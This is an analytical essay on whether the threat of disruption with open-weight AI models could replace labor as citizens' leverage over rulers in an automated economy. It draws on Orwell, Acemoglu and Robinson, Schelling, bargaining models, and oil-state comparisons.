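# The threat of disruption as citizens' leverage when their labor is no longer needed

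## How work and weapons gave citizens leverage, and the case for open AI models

Citizens have leverage over a ruler when they can win concessions by harming its interests, or threatening to, if it refuses. "Ruler" here means whoever controls the state, whether a king, a party or an elected government. Since the industrial revolution, much of this leverage has come from the ruler's need for citizens to work, pay taxes and fight as conscripts, which they can refuse to do.

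Artificial intelligence (AI) could end rulers' dependence on their citizens. If machines do most of the work, generate most of the revenue and do the fighting, a ruler will lose little when citizens stop working. The ability to cause damaging disruption might give citizens leverage instead. On this view, AI models that anyone can download would play the role that rifles play in older arguments about popular resistance.

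### Two kinds of leverage

Labor leverage comes from being able to withhold work, taxes or military service that the ruler needs, most plainly in a strike. Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, published on his personal website, lists truck drivers who can halt an economy, police who can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers who can mutiny. However rich or well armed the powerful are, they depend on people who can withdraw their contribution, and Borretti thinks this limits how badly they can treat everyone else.

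Taxes give citizens a less visible form of leverage, because a state that depends on their earnings has a reason to keep them earning, and sometimes a reason to seek their consent before taxing them. European rulers sought this consent through representative assemblies, and Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, cite earlier scholars who thought that rulers raised more money this way than by levying taxes without consent. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of a tax on AI use, argues that a state that draws most of its revenue from AI capital loses its incentive to look after citizens, much as some oil states have.

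*The development of democracy in Sweden*, a chronology from the Swedish parliament, includes both military service and strikes. Sweden introduced national military service for men in 1901, and campaigners for the vote took up the slogan "One man – one gun – one vote". In 1902 more than 120,000 people joined a general strike for universal and equal suffrage. A chronology can't show which of these pressures, if either, moved the government.

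There is broader evidence, at least for the leverage that came from work. *Who Revolts* used new data on the social makeup of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes led to democracy more often than other movements did, and more often than when there was no mass movement. When the study looked at the two groups separately and accounted for other explanations, the result for industrial workers held up very well, but the result for the middle classes was mixed. This is roughly what we would expect if labor gave citizens leverage. But industrial workers also lived close together and had unions, so the finding doesn't cleanly separate the effect of being able to stop production from the effect of being easier to organize.

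Marxist Sociology's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), a scholar's summary of his own article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, traces democracy to the capacity of the poor "to disrupt the routines of the rich". Much of that disruption came from workers stopping work, which hurt because employers and states needed their labor, so the argument may not extend to other kinds of disruption.

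Disruption leverage, as the term is used from here on, comes from being able to damage or halt what the ruler values, whether or not the ruler needs one's work. That independence from work is its only advantage over a strike, and it lacks several features that made strikes useful for bargaining. Strikers can go back to work and restore most of what the ruler was losing, whereas damage may be permanent. A strike also needs large numbers, so the ruler can get some idea from its size of how many people are angry, while a handful of people can cause disruption without representing anyone else. A ruler that needs its workers has a reason to keep them alive and out of prison, but it has no such reason to spare a saboteur whose work is worthless to it.

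Some acts, such as sabotage, fall in between. Borretti lists the factory worker who sabotages a machine alongside the striker. But the worker has access to the machine because of his job, so automation removes this kind of disruption along with the strike, and any replacement has to come from outside the workplace.

### Orwell's rule about weapons

The idea that citizens' freedom depends on which weapons they can get is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, a column published in the British weekly *Tribune* in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. Orwell complained that almost nobody had asked how hard the new bomb was to make, which he considered the most urgent question about it.

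Orwell proposed as a rule that when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, the age will tend toward despotism, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

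Orwell drew his evidence from history. Gunsmiths could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere, and he thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it, and it was cheap and easy to smuggle. Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". After that, he wrote, every military development had favored the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one. Five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939, and only three could by 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further, because only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build it.

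Orwell thought the trend might be reversed by a weapon, or more broadly a method of fighting, that did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant. Had the bomb turned out as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have ended the centralized police state, but it might equally have plunged the world "back into barbarism". The founding text of the argument therefore already contains the main objection to it, that a weapon available to anyone for use against a tyrant could also be used against other people.

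This is a columnist's rule of thumb, and Orwell expected exceptions. It is also awkward to apply to AI, because the most capable models are expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy. Training one takes large clusters of chips and a great deal of electricity (together called compute), which puts it in the same class as the battleship. The cost of running a model falls in between. Small models fit on a laptop, but large ones need serious hardware, and whoever owns more hardware can run more copies for longer. A citizen with a downloaded model may therefore have the same kind of weapon as the state, but far less capacity to run it.

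### What the rifle did, and what the railway did

Orwell was thinking about people who used guns against the state or a foreign occupier. Firearms may also have given political leverage to people who fought for the state. If effective warfare took millions of riflemen, states needed those men, who could ask for something in return.

Onorato and colleagues tested much of that story and found a smaller role for the rifle. Their data cover the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In war years, the average army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Because populations were also growing, the share of people under arms is more informative. It stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent for three centuries, then doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth, mostly because of the two world wars.

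They then looked for shifts at three dates: 1789, for the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms; 1859, when an army first made significant use of railways in war; and 1970, for the arrival of effective cruise missiles. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found no significant shift after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. After 1970, that share fell by a similar amount.

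Their explanation is logistics. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, and one numbering in the millions would have quickly starved. Railways made mass armies possible, and they argue that breech-loading rifles and the telegraph then made such armies substantially more desirable. Later, precision weapons let states deliver explosive force from a distance, which reduced the need for masses of soldiers. The argument is stronger for railways. Countries with more track mobilized more people, and with a few exceptions governments did not lay extra track because they expected a war. They have no comparable assurance for missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. The journal version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), kept the main findings.

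The evidence that military service leads to political rights is weaker. Onorato and colleagues note that states mobilizing a large part of the population have often granted new rights to those who fight, and that the claim linking service to rights goes back to an Athenian text of the fifth century BC. A handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. But the rights that come with service need not be democratic. In their example, soldiers of the People's Liberation Army in 1940s China fought after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. They also tested statistically whether political rights produced bigger armies, not whether bigger armies produced rights.

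Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it had stopped drafting. This suggests that military service was not the only thing sustaining their right to vote. Both states still needed workers and taxpayers, so the episode shows only that democracy can survive the loss of one form of labor leverage while the others remain. Advanced AI might remove all these forms of leverage within a few decades.

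The rifle gave citizens leverage in two ways. It added to the state's demand for soldiers, and it let people resist a state that had never wanted them armed. Precision weapons have already weakened the demand for soldiers, and automated warfare would end it. The ability to resist could in principle survive, because a rebel's weapon can hurt the state whether or not the state has any use for the rebel.

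Rulers' need for soldiers was connected to their fear of revolt. A conscript army is made up of armed citizens, and rulers feared popular uprisings partly because their own soldiers might refuse to fire or change sides. If machines replaced those soldiers, the state would no longer need citizens to fight, and a popular uprising would lose its potential allies in the army.

### The case for open models as the new rifle

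An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model instead of using it only through the company's own products (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models (often called frontier models) closed. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models built to run on a laptop. It said it would also release an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

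Open models give citizens leverage mainly because their release is permanent. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a very dangerous path. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, which is skeptical of him, summarizes his reasoning that once the weights are public, no one can monitor abuse or revoke access. That permanence troubles people worried about misuse but appeals to people worried about tyranny, because a government can't disarm citizens by recalling the model.

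*OSD 384*, a July 2026 newsletter from Open Source Defense, comes closest to making the comparison with guns explicit. Open Source Defense is an American gun-rights group that also invests in companies it sees as increasing individual freedom. It wrote the newsletter in response to a 20-day period when the public had no open access to Fable, an Anthropic model. The group agrees that AI is dangerous but denies that it should therefore be regulated. It cites the internet as a precedent, calling it dangerous and disruptive too, but thinks it did enormous good because governments mostly left it alone. The group wants AI companies to sue the government instead of cooperating with it.

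Americans usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Open Source Defense thinks the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, fits better as technology grows more dangerous, because it reflects the idea "that dangerous technology should be decentralized". The group expects the good effects of spreading such technology to counter the bad ones, and it wants people to treat the rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI in the same way.

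Open Source Defense makes a claim about who should hold AI, but it doesn't say what citizens would do with it if a government turned on them. It describes no threat, demand or way of extracting a concession. The newsletter doesn't discuss open weights either, though a reader does in a comment. The reader argues that a government can easily pressure companies with huge operating losses and hardware needs, but can't do so as easily with models that run locally, and that the earlier political fights over encryption "were won by being impossible to stop" more than by legal argument. The Second Amendment is also an odd foundation for a case that depends only on the rifle's use against the state, because its text gives a militia as the reason for the right, which makes citizens the state's defenders as well as its potential opponents.

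Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the most prominent case for wide access, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 10, 2026. He proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning an AI beyond human capacity, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superhuman ability to break into computers could get in almost anywhere, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses. He also argues that an imbalance between individuals and government could lead to totalitarianism, so superintelligence must "primarily" empower individuals, who should have private AI agents whose contents not even Meta can see. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports an interview in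 which he said he worries more about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others raise.

Zuckerberg relies on competition, litigation and better security as checks, and he doesn't argue for sabotage or for deterring a government by threat. To guard against misuse, he wants the defenders of society always to have more power and resources, including more compute and in some cases more advanced models. He proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can protect critical systems before the public gets access. If that worked, a citizen who tried to disrupt those systems would probably fail. He also expects plenty of jobs in the future, so he doesn't share the disruption argument's premise that citizens' labor will no longer be needed.

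He wants a balance that favors individuals but also wants law enforcement and the military to keep an advantage, and he doesn't say what would restrain a government that misused its early access. Much of the access he promises also runs through Meta's own services. A private mode stops Meta from reading a user's data, but a government could still press the company to cut the user off. Only the downloadable models avoid that risk. Meta also has commercial reasons to favor openness, though they don't make the argument wrong. Nolan points out that its recent models have fallen short of its rivals' and that open releases set it apart.

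The full case for open models as the new rifle therefore has to be put together from parts that different people supplied for different purposes. It would go roughly like this:

1. Once AI does the work and the fighting, a ruler loses nothing that it needs when citizens refuse to work, pay or serve.
2. The ruler will still value things that other people can damage, an automated economy above all.
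3. Capable open-weight models put the ability to do such damage into many hands, and nobody can recall them.
4. A ruler that knows this will concede something to citizens in order to avoid the damage.

People who worry about this future generally agree on the first premise. The third takes up Orwell's hope for a method of fighting that doesn't need a giant factory. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth, because being able to hurt someone isn't enough to make them agree to anything.

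### Work, violence and coordination

Borretti offers a compact way to see what is missing. He starts from the observation that groups with political power have historically had weapons and the ability to act together. Voters in modern democracies don't fit, since they mostly threaten no violence, so he adds work as a substitute:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

A group has a say in the political order if and only if it has material leverage over the state, whether violent or economic, and can coordinate to use it. Medieval peasants had leverage because they grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they couldn't coordinate to use it. Industrial workers had leverage and could coordinate. Soviet citizens were literate and did all the work, but Borretti attributes their weakness to surveillance and censorship, which broke their ability to coordinate.

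He thinks advanced AI removes every term. It takes over the work that matters materially, and AI-controlled weapons beat people with rifles. AI also makes analysis so cheap that a state can in effect assign a capable intelligence analyst to each person, which makes coordination very hard. Full employment wouldn't help much. People who move into care, teaching, hospitality and entertainment may like their jobs better, but even a worldwide strike by podcasters wouldn't stop any materially important work.

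Borretti considers the objection that rich countries moved into services long ago without becoming more authoritarian. He replies that the material part of the economy stays vital however small it gets. France is about 80 percent services, and strikes in the rest can still paralyze it. He doesn't much like this reply because it is hard to falsify, since it allows democracies to look healthy until the last essential worker becomes dispensable. He thinks institutional inertia is the most likely reason his prediction might fail, because the people with jobs and guns may not want chaos. Borretti says his formula isn't a complete theory, and it is cruder than the rest of the essay because it treats power as something a group either has or lacks, but it does identify the problem.

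The threat of disruption would take the place of violence in the formula. If open models gave citizens the means to hurt an automated state, which rifles no longer do, they would restore the material half of the formula but not coordination. A few people with a capable model might do damage that once took a mass movement, but bargaining would still require coordination, because someone has to state a demand and the ruler has to believe that this person can call the damage off. Zuckerberg's private agents may matter more here than anything in his remarks on cybersecurity, since people who can talk without the state listening can at least agree on what they want.

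Automation also threatens the way crowds have beaten governments that heavily outgunned them. A large enough crowd makes the regime's guards wonder whether the protesters are right, or whether their own neighbors are among them. Some guards stand aside, others then see their position as hopeless and follow, and the government falls without losing a battle. East Germany in 1989 is the standard example. Revolutionaries have not always had the numbers, and in some revolutions better cohesion probably mattered more, but in either case the outcome depended on whether human guards held firm. Machines would not stand aside out of sympathy for the protesters, concern for neighbors in the crowd, or a sense that their position was hopeless.

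A generous settlement reached early may therefore not be enough. Suppose a democracy grants everyone a basic income while citizens can still strike and revolt, but later stops being a democracy. If citizens can no longer do either by then, nothing obliges the new rulers to keep paying. Citizens need leverage for as long as they depend on the settlement, so it matters whether the threat of disruption could provide it once work and war no longer do.

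### What the threat would have to achieve

Disruption would win a concession only if the ruler judged it more damaging than the concession. Orwell's condition that there be no answer to the weapon matters here, because a ruler can spend money and use AI to make attacks less likely to succeed. If Zuckerberg is right that spreading capable models makes computer systems safer overall, open models would weaken the threat they are supposed to give citizens.

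The ruler would also have to believe the threat. Citizens depend for food, transport and heat on the economy they would be threatening to halt, and those who live on state payments may suffer sooner than the ruler does. Strikers also give up wages, but they can choose how long to stay out. Bargaining theory covers in detail the problem of convincing an opponent that you would carry out a threat that also harms you.

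A credible threat isn't enough, because the ruler also needs a reason to think that conceding will help. A union can end a strike, but nobody can speak for everyone who has downloaded a model. If the attacks will continue anyway, the ruler gains nothing by conceding. Openness keeps a government from disarming citizens, but it also keeps citizens from disarming one another, including the few who want mass death and have no demands.

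Finally, the people making the threat would have to survive the state's response. Workers' leverage gave them some protection, because a state that imprisoned all its miners would get no coal. A state that doesn't need the people threatening it doesn't have that reason to hold back. An attack that frightened the public without crippling the state could also win support for a crackdown that the state couldn't have carried out before.

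## How a threat of disruption wins a concession

A ruler facing a threat of sabotage could give citizens some of what they want, or refuse and risk an attack. It could also arrest or frighten potential attackers, or pay for hardening (defenses that make attacks less likely to succeed, or less damaging if they do). The citizens would then see what the ruler had done and decide whether to attack.

Economists have studied a closely related bargain in which the threat is revolution. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known version, which Acemoglu explains in full in his MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026).

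### The revolution constraint

In the model, a rich elite holds power and the poor majority has no vote. At the start of each period, everyone learns how dangerous the poor are, which depends on how well they can organize. The elite then chooses a tax that pays for equal transfers to everyone, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share µ of the economy's productive capacity. The poor then take all the remaining output, and the elite gets nothing.

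Let θ be the elite's share of income. With no revolution and no transfers, the poor receive 1 − θ of the economy's income. After a revolution they would receive 1 − µ of it. They therefore prefer to revolt when

θ > µ

The elite has to make a concession when the poor would gain from a revolution, a condition Acemoglu calls the revolution constraint. Suppose the elite takes 60 percent of income and the poor get 40 percent. If a revolution would destroy 40 percent of the economy, the poor could take the remaining 60 percent, so the elite has to offer them something. If it would destroy 70 percent, the poor would end up with only 30 percent, and the elite can ignore them.

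The poor in this model threaten to seize the economy rather than to stop working, so the model looks encouraging for citizens whose labor nobody needs. If almost all income went to the owners of machines, θ would be close to 1, and even a very destructive revolution would leave citizens better off. But the model assumes that citizens would win and could run what they captured, and those assumptions are least likely to hold when machines guard the economy.

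Sabotage destroys value without transferring any of it. Suppose citizens destroy a share d of total output Y and still receive the same share, 1 − θ, of what is left. Their income falls from (1 − θ)Y to (1 − θ)(1 − d)Y. If they instead live on a fixed payment from the state, sabotage at best leaves that payment unchanged. So, unlike revolution, sabotage cannot by itself make citizens better off at any level of inequality. They gain only if it persuades the ruler to concede.

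The ruler also has less to fear from sabotage than from revolution. The elite will give up a great deal to prevent a revolution because it would lose everything in one, whereas it would lose only what the sabotage damages.

This limits what the historical evidence can tell us. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, which fits the idea that the fear of revolution can be enough to bring reform. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that this fear was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote, though they accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed.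 Acemoglu says that some of the statistical work fits the theory, but much remains to be done. In all these cases, rulers feared losing control of the state. Oman is a closer parallel as far as labor is concerned, because it relied on oil revenue when it made concessions during a rebellion, but its rebels also wanted to take power.

### What a ruler would pay to avoid sabotage

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. An automated economy produces Y in a year. If the ruler refuses the citizens' demand, they attack, and with probability p the attack destroys a share d of the year's output. Refusing therefore costs the ruler pdY on average. It can instead spend H on hardening, which lowers the probability of success to p′, and then refusing costs H + p′dY. Since the ruler will choose the cheaper way to refuse, the most it would pay to prevent the attack is

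the smaller of pdY and H + p′dY

Let Y = 100, d = 0.1 and p = 0.5. Without hardening, the ruler expects to lose 5 and would pay up to 5. Suppose hardening costs H = 1 and cuts the probability to p′ = 0.1. Refusing then costs the ruler 1 for defenses plus 1 in expected damage, so the most the ruler would pay falls from 5 to 2. The citizens lose more than half their leverage, even though they are just as angry and willing to attack.

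| Case | Cost of refusing without hardening | Cost of refusing with hardening | Most the ruler would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hardening costs 5 instead of 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hardening costs 0.2 instead of 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output is 1,000, hardening still costs 1 | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Output is 1,000, hardening costs 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Cheaper hardening lowers the ceiling on the concession, but never below the damage that attacks would still cause, which is 1 in the starting case. If hardening stopped every attack, the ruler would never concede more than the defenses cost.

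Growth helps the citizens, at least in absolute terms. If output rises a hundredfold to 10,000 and hardening still costs 1, the ceiling is 101, slightly more than the whole economy produced at the start. That is about 1 percent of output, but 1 percent of a very rich economy might support everyone comfortably. I think this is the best case for disruption leverage, though it relies on the assumptions that attackers could still destroy a tenth of an economy a hundred times larger, and that a much richer ruler would buy no better defenses.

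In the model, repression, like hardening, costs money and makes an attack less likely, and the ruler will use whichever option is cheapest. In Acemoglu's version, repression destroys a share of everyone's income while it lasts, and the elite resorts to it when that share is small enough. The more unequal the society, the larger the loss the elite will accept, because democracy would redistribute more of its income. Automation could make repression more likely both by increasing inequality and by removing one of the losses it causes, the lost output of people in prison or in hiding.

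The illustration also ignores that a ruler may care about more than output. A ruler might pay well above the ceiling if a successful attack would make it look weak enough to invite a coup, though paying could make it look weak too. And the model treats the number of attacks as fixed, when attackers may respond to better defenses by trying harder. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, modeled gangs that demand money from shops and found that more police protection can lead gangs to increase their activity. They also found that gangs may destroy property even when everyone in the model behaves rationally, so a ruler and its opponents may not always find a deal that avoids the damage.

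### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The ceiling assumes that refusal leads to an attack. But once the ruler has refused, the threat has failed, and carrying it out exposes the attackers to prison or worse and damages an economy they live on. The economist Thomas Schelling makes the general point in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a study of how states bargain with force. He writes that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", and that unless people do it for sport or revenge, its only use is to change what someone else decides.

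A ruler that understands this can call the bluff. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyzes someone who can't commit to carrying out a threat if refused, or to holding back if paid. In the paper's model, the threat can be carried out only once, and it extracts nothing if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off.

A threat is believable if the threatener would gain from carrying it out, but then payment may not prevent the attack. If the game has a known end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener goes ahead, since payment wouldn't have stopped the attack. If the game has no fixed end, the victim can prevent an attack by paying a little at a time, because the threatener holds back to receive the next payment. A monthly income would therefore work better than a single large settlement. The arrangement would also work best on people who would otherwise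 want to attack, which is an uncomfortable basis for a social contract.

Threateners usually rely on reputation to be believed when an attack would do them more harm than good. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling says the United States would fight for California partly because nobody would believe its other promises if it didn't. He adds that words alone can't create a real commitment, because a commitment has value only if it is visibly hard to escape. A union can build this kind of reputation over decades of strikes. Anonymous people with downloaded models have no reputation to protect, and if one of them backs down, nobody else's reputation suffers.

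Desperation could partly replace reputation in making a threat credible. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that revolts are more likely in recessions, when people give up less by causing turmoil. Citizens without jobs would have no wages to lose, but if the state supported them, they could lose that support. A fairly generous ruler would therefore face a less credible threat than a cruel one.

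### Whether paying would stop the attacks

A ruler that believes a threat has no reason to concede unless conceding would prevent the disruption. Schelling's condition is that the violence must be "avoidable by accommodation". The evidence on this comes mostly from threats between states. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book about efforts to make countries give up nuclear weapons programs, reports three counts of how often American threats have succeeded, which give rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent. Given American strength, these rates ought to be higher if strength were enough.

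The book calls its explanation the assurance dilemma. Anything a government does to convince its target that punishment is coming also makes it harder to convince the target that complying will prevent it. In the 1990s Iraq's leaders concluded that nothing they did would end sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he defied the inspectors.

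Libya's nuclear program shows that a threat may not win a concession unless its target also believes that conceding is safe. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Muammar Qaddafi had every reason to believe an American threat, but he asked for assurances instead of giving in. The United States and Britain spent a long time persuading him that he could disarm safely, and they kept anyone who might wreck a deal out of the talks. He gave up the program that year. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped overthrow him, which probably made other rulers in his position less willing to trust such assurances.

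Targets also hesitate to concede when several opponents can punish them independently, since satisfying one may not stop another. The book's remedy is for the coercer to show that it controls the other opponents. This is nearly impossible with open-weight models, because anyone can download one, and some who do may not want a concession.

In the illustration, citizens can win much less if a settlement leaves some of the risk in place. If it satisfies most of the potential attackers and removes four-fifths of the risk, the ruler still expects to lose 1 from the rest, so the most it would pay falls from 2 to 1. If the settlement removes only one-fifth of the risk, the ruler will buy the defenses whether or not it settles. Settling then saves it only a fifth of the damage that gets past the defenses, so the most it would pay is 0.2.

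The assurance doesn't need to be perfect, though. In 2003 Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in response to American military threats, even though the United States made no attempt to reassure it. The concession was partial, and some of the work moved underground.

A ruler might also concede without negotiating with anyone. If attacks came mainly from people who were poor and angry, giving everyone a decent income might reduce them, even if the attackers had no leader who could sign a deal. This seems to me the most plausible way around both the credibility problem and the assurance problem, because the ruler would be responding to a rate of attacks it could observe rather than to anyone's promise. It works only if the income reduces attacks, and does so more cheaply than guards and better software.

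### Who would take the risk

A concession such as a basic income or the vote goes to everyone, including people who stayed at home. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue their common interests for this reason, and Gordon Tullock applied the argument to revolutions. In the illustration, if a million citizens share a concession of 2, each gets two-millionths of a unit whether or not they took part, while the attackers bear all the risk.

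Acemoglu and Robinson assume away the free-rider problem. In their paper on the franchise, the winners of a revolution can exclude anyone who didn't join from the redistribution. In their theory of political transitions, each participant in a revolution benefits privately because the poor seize assets. Saboteurs seize nothing, so they have no assets to reserve for those who took part.

One advantage of sabotage over revolution is that nobody has to persuade a million people to act at once. One more person in a crowd of a million makes almost no difference, but one capable saboteur might make a large one. However, the saboteur doesn't get a bigger share of the concession, so the people who act will be those with some other motive, such as conviction, hatred or money.

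A threat of disruption may not help citizens as a whole, because people who can damage an economy can demand payment for themselves, as criminal gangs do. A private payment gives them a much better reason to take risks than a benefit shared with the whole population. The ruler may also prefer to pay them privately. If only a few hundred people can carry out a serious attack, hiring or bribing them would cost far less than supporting everyone, and the rest of the citizens would get nothing.

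### What a strike does better

All of these difficulties also arise in strikes, but they are easier to deal with there. Strikers can choose how long to stay out, so their threat never depends on one ruinous act. They also want their jobs back, so an employer that settles can expect them to return and will find out the next day whether they have. Workmates can see who has gone in to work during a strike, which makes it harder to benefit from the strike without taking part.

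A strike also differs from sabotage in what the other side gains by settling. An employer can pay for the concession out of the output that returns when the strike ends, while a ruler that settles with saboteurs gets no new output and only keeps what it already had.

In *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) model talks between a firm and a union in which each side can do damage as well as refuse to agree. The union can neglect the machines, and management can gradually switch to technology that suits the workers less. Each side can aim the damage at the outcomes the other likes best without hurting itself. They take turns destroying some of the possible outcomes and making an offer. If each act of destruction is small and both sides know all of this in advance, they settle in the first round after almost no damage, on terms that reflect how much harm each could have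 done.

That is encouraging for disruption leverage, because it means the power to destroy can influence a bargain even when it is hardly used. But the firm in this model needs the workers and earns nothing without a deal, so their power to damage the machines adds to leverage they already have. Without a deal, an automated state would still keep all its output except what saboteurs destroyed. The model also has only two parties, each able to accept an offer and ensure that the agreement holds.

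Dasgupta and Maskin mention earlier work by Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, in which people can protect themselves from heavy taxation by a majority because they are able to destroy their own endowments. A strike is similar, because strikers give up a day of their own labor, but it hurts the other side only as long as that side wants the labor. After automation, citizens would still be free to strike, but doing so would be harmless. A saboteur can get around this only by damaging someone else's property, which brings back the problems that strikers had mostly solved.

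### Whether the ruler would keep its promise

A ruler who starts paying because of a threat will be tempted to stop once the danger has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, identifies this kind of commitment problem as a reason why bad institutions last. Rulers can't credibly promise what they will do later, so citizens may reject an offer that would have left both sides better off.

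A promise of payments is worth more to citizens the more often their threat returns. In Acemoglu's model, payments that last only as long as the danger does are worth a fraction 1 − β(1 − q) of the same payments made forever, where q is the chance that citizens are dangerous in any given year and β is how much they value a payment next year compared with one now. If β is 0.9, the elite's promise is worth only 19 percent of a permanent income when citizens are dangerous one year in ten, and 91 percent when they are dangerous nine years in ten. Citizens can do somewhat better by punishing a broken promise with revolution at the next opportunity, which gives the elite a reason to pay something even in quiet years. But Acemoglu shows that what the elite can credibly promise is still limited.

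When the threat is rare, the elite may have to offer the vote, because citizens who are strong now but expect to be weak later want to turn their temporary strength into formal power. The elite has less need to share power if the threat is frequent, since its promises of transfers are then believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state.

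Open weights seem to make the threat frequent, because nobody can withdraw a published model, whereas crowds go home and organizations can collapse. If possessing a model were all that mattered, citizens could threaten disruption almost all the time (q would be close to 1). A ruler's promise of a basic income would then be nearly as good as a permanent guarantee, so citizens would be more likely to get an income than a share in government.

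The file lasts, but the threat depends on what someone can do with it. The ruler can use newer models and far more compute to improve its defenses every year, while the old model stays the same. Suppose that in the illustration both the cost of hardening and the chance that an attack gets through halve each year. The ceiling then falls from 2 to 1 after one year, to 0.5 after two and to 0.25 after three. Citizens would still have their weapon, but the ruler would have less reason each year to make concessions to them. Whether defenders actually gain an advantage over attackers in this way is partly an empirical question about cybersecurity, and the answer could differ by type of attack.

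To keep up, citizens would need a steady supply of new open models not too far behind the ruler's own. A government can't take back models that have already been released, but it can stop companies from releasing new ones or limit who gets the chips to run them. The permanence of open weights therefore protects citizens from suddenly losing the models they have, but does much less to keep those models from becoming obsolete.

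If citizens expect this, they should use their leverage early and ask for something that is hard to take away. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, that is the vote. They assume that a ruler can't withdraw it, because people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. In their theory of political transitions, however, the elite can stage coups, which are more likely in very unequal societies because democracy costs the rich more there. Argentina introduced universal male suffrage in 1912 and lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In another model, from Acemoglu's lectures, the elite can buy informal influence whether or not citizens have the vote. Under democracy it spends just enough more to cancel the citizens' advantage, so it is as likely as before to get the economic rules it wants. When it wins, it can also end democracy. A smaller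 elite is more likely to get its way, because each member keeps a larger share of what the elite gains. If a few people owned most of an automated economy, they would be well placed to buy influence in this way.

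## What oil states concede to people whose work they do not need

No fully automated state exists yet, so the closest evidence of how one would treat its citizens comes from rentier states. These states get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work, so their rulers lose little when most citizens stop working. If labor were their only leverage, these citizens would get almost nothing.

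Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their case about AI on a comparison with oil states. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" to work the same way. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would get no return from spending on schools, and a company that ran on AI would have no reason to pay salaries. They suggest watching government revenue for signs of this change. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

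### Two oil states with the same income

Theorists disagree about how oil money affects the way rulers treat citizens. Rentier state theory predicts that rulers will buy political peace with generous welfare. Formal models predict neglect, because a ruler living on oil gains less from a healthy, educated workforce and has more to fear from an educated public. Most statistical studies find that resource income goes with worse health and schooling. But most of these studies compare oil states with countries that have the same economic output per person. Oil raises output without improving schooling, so the comparison makes oil states look worse than they are.

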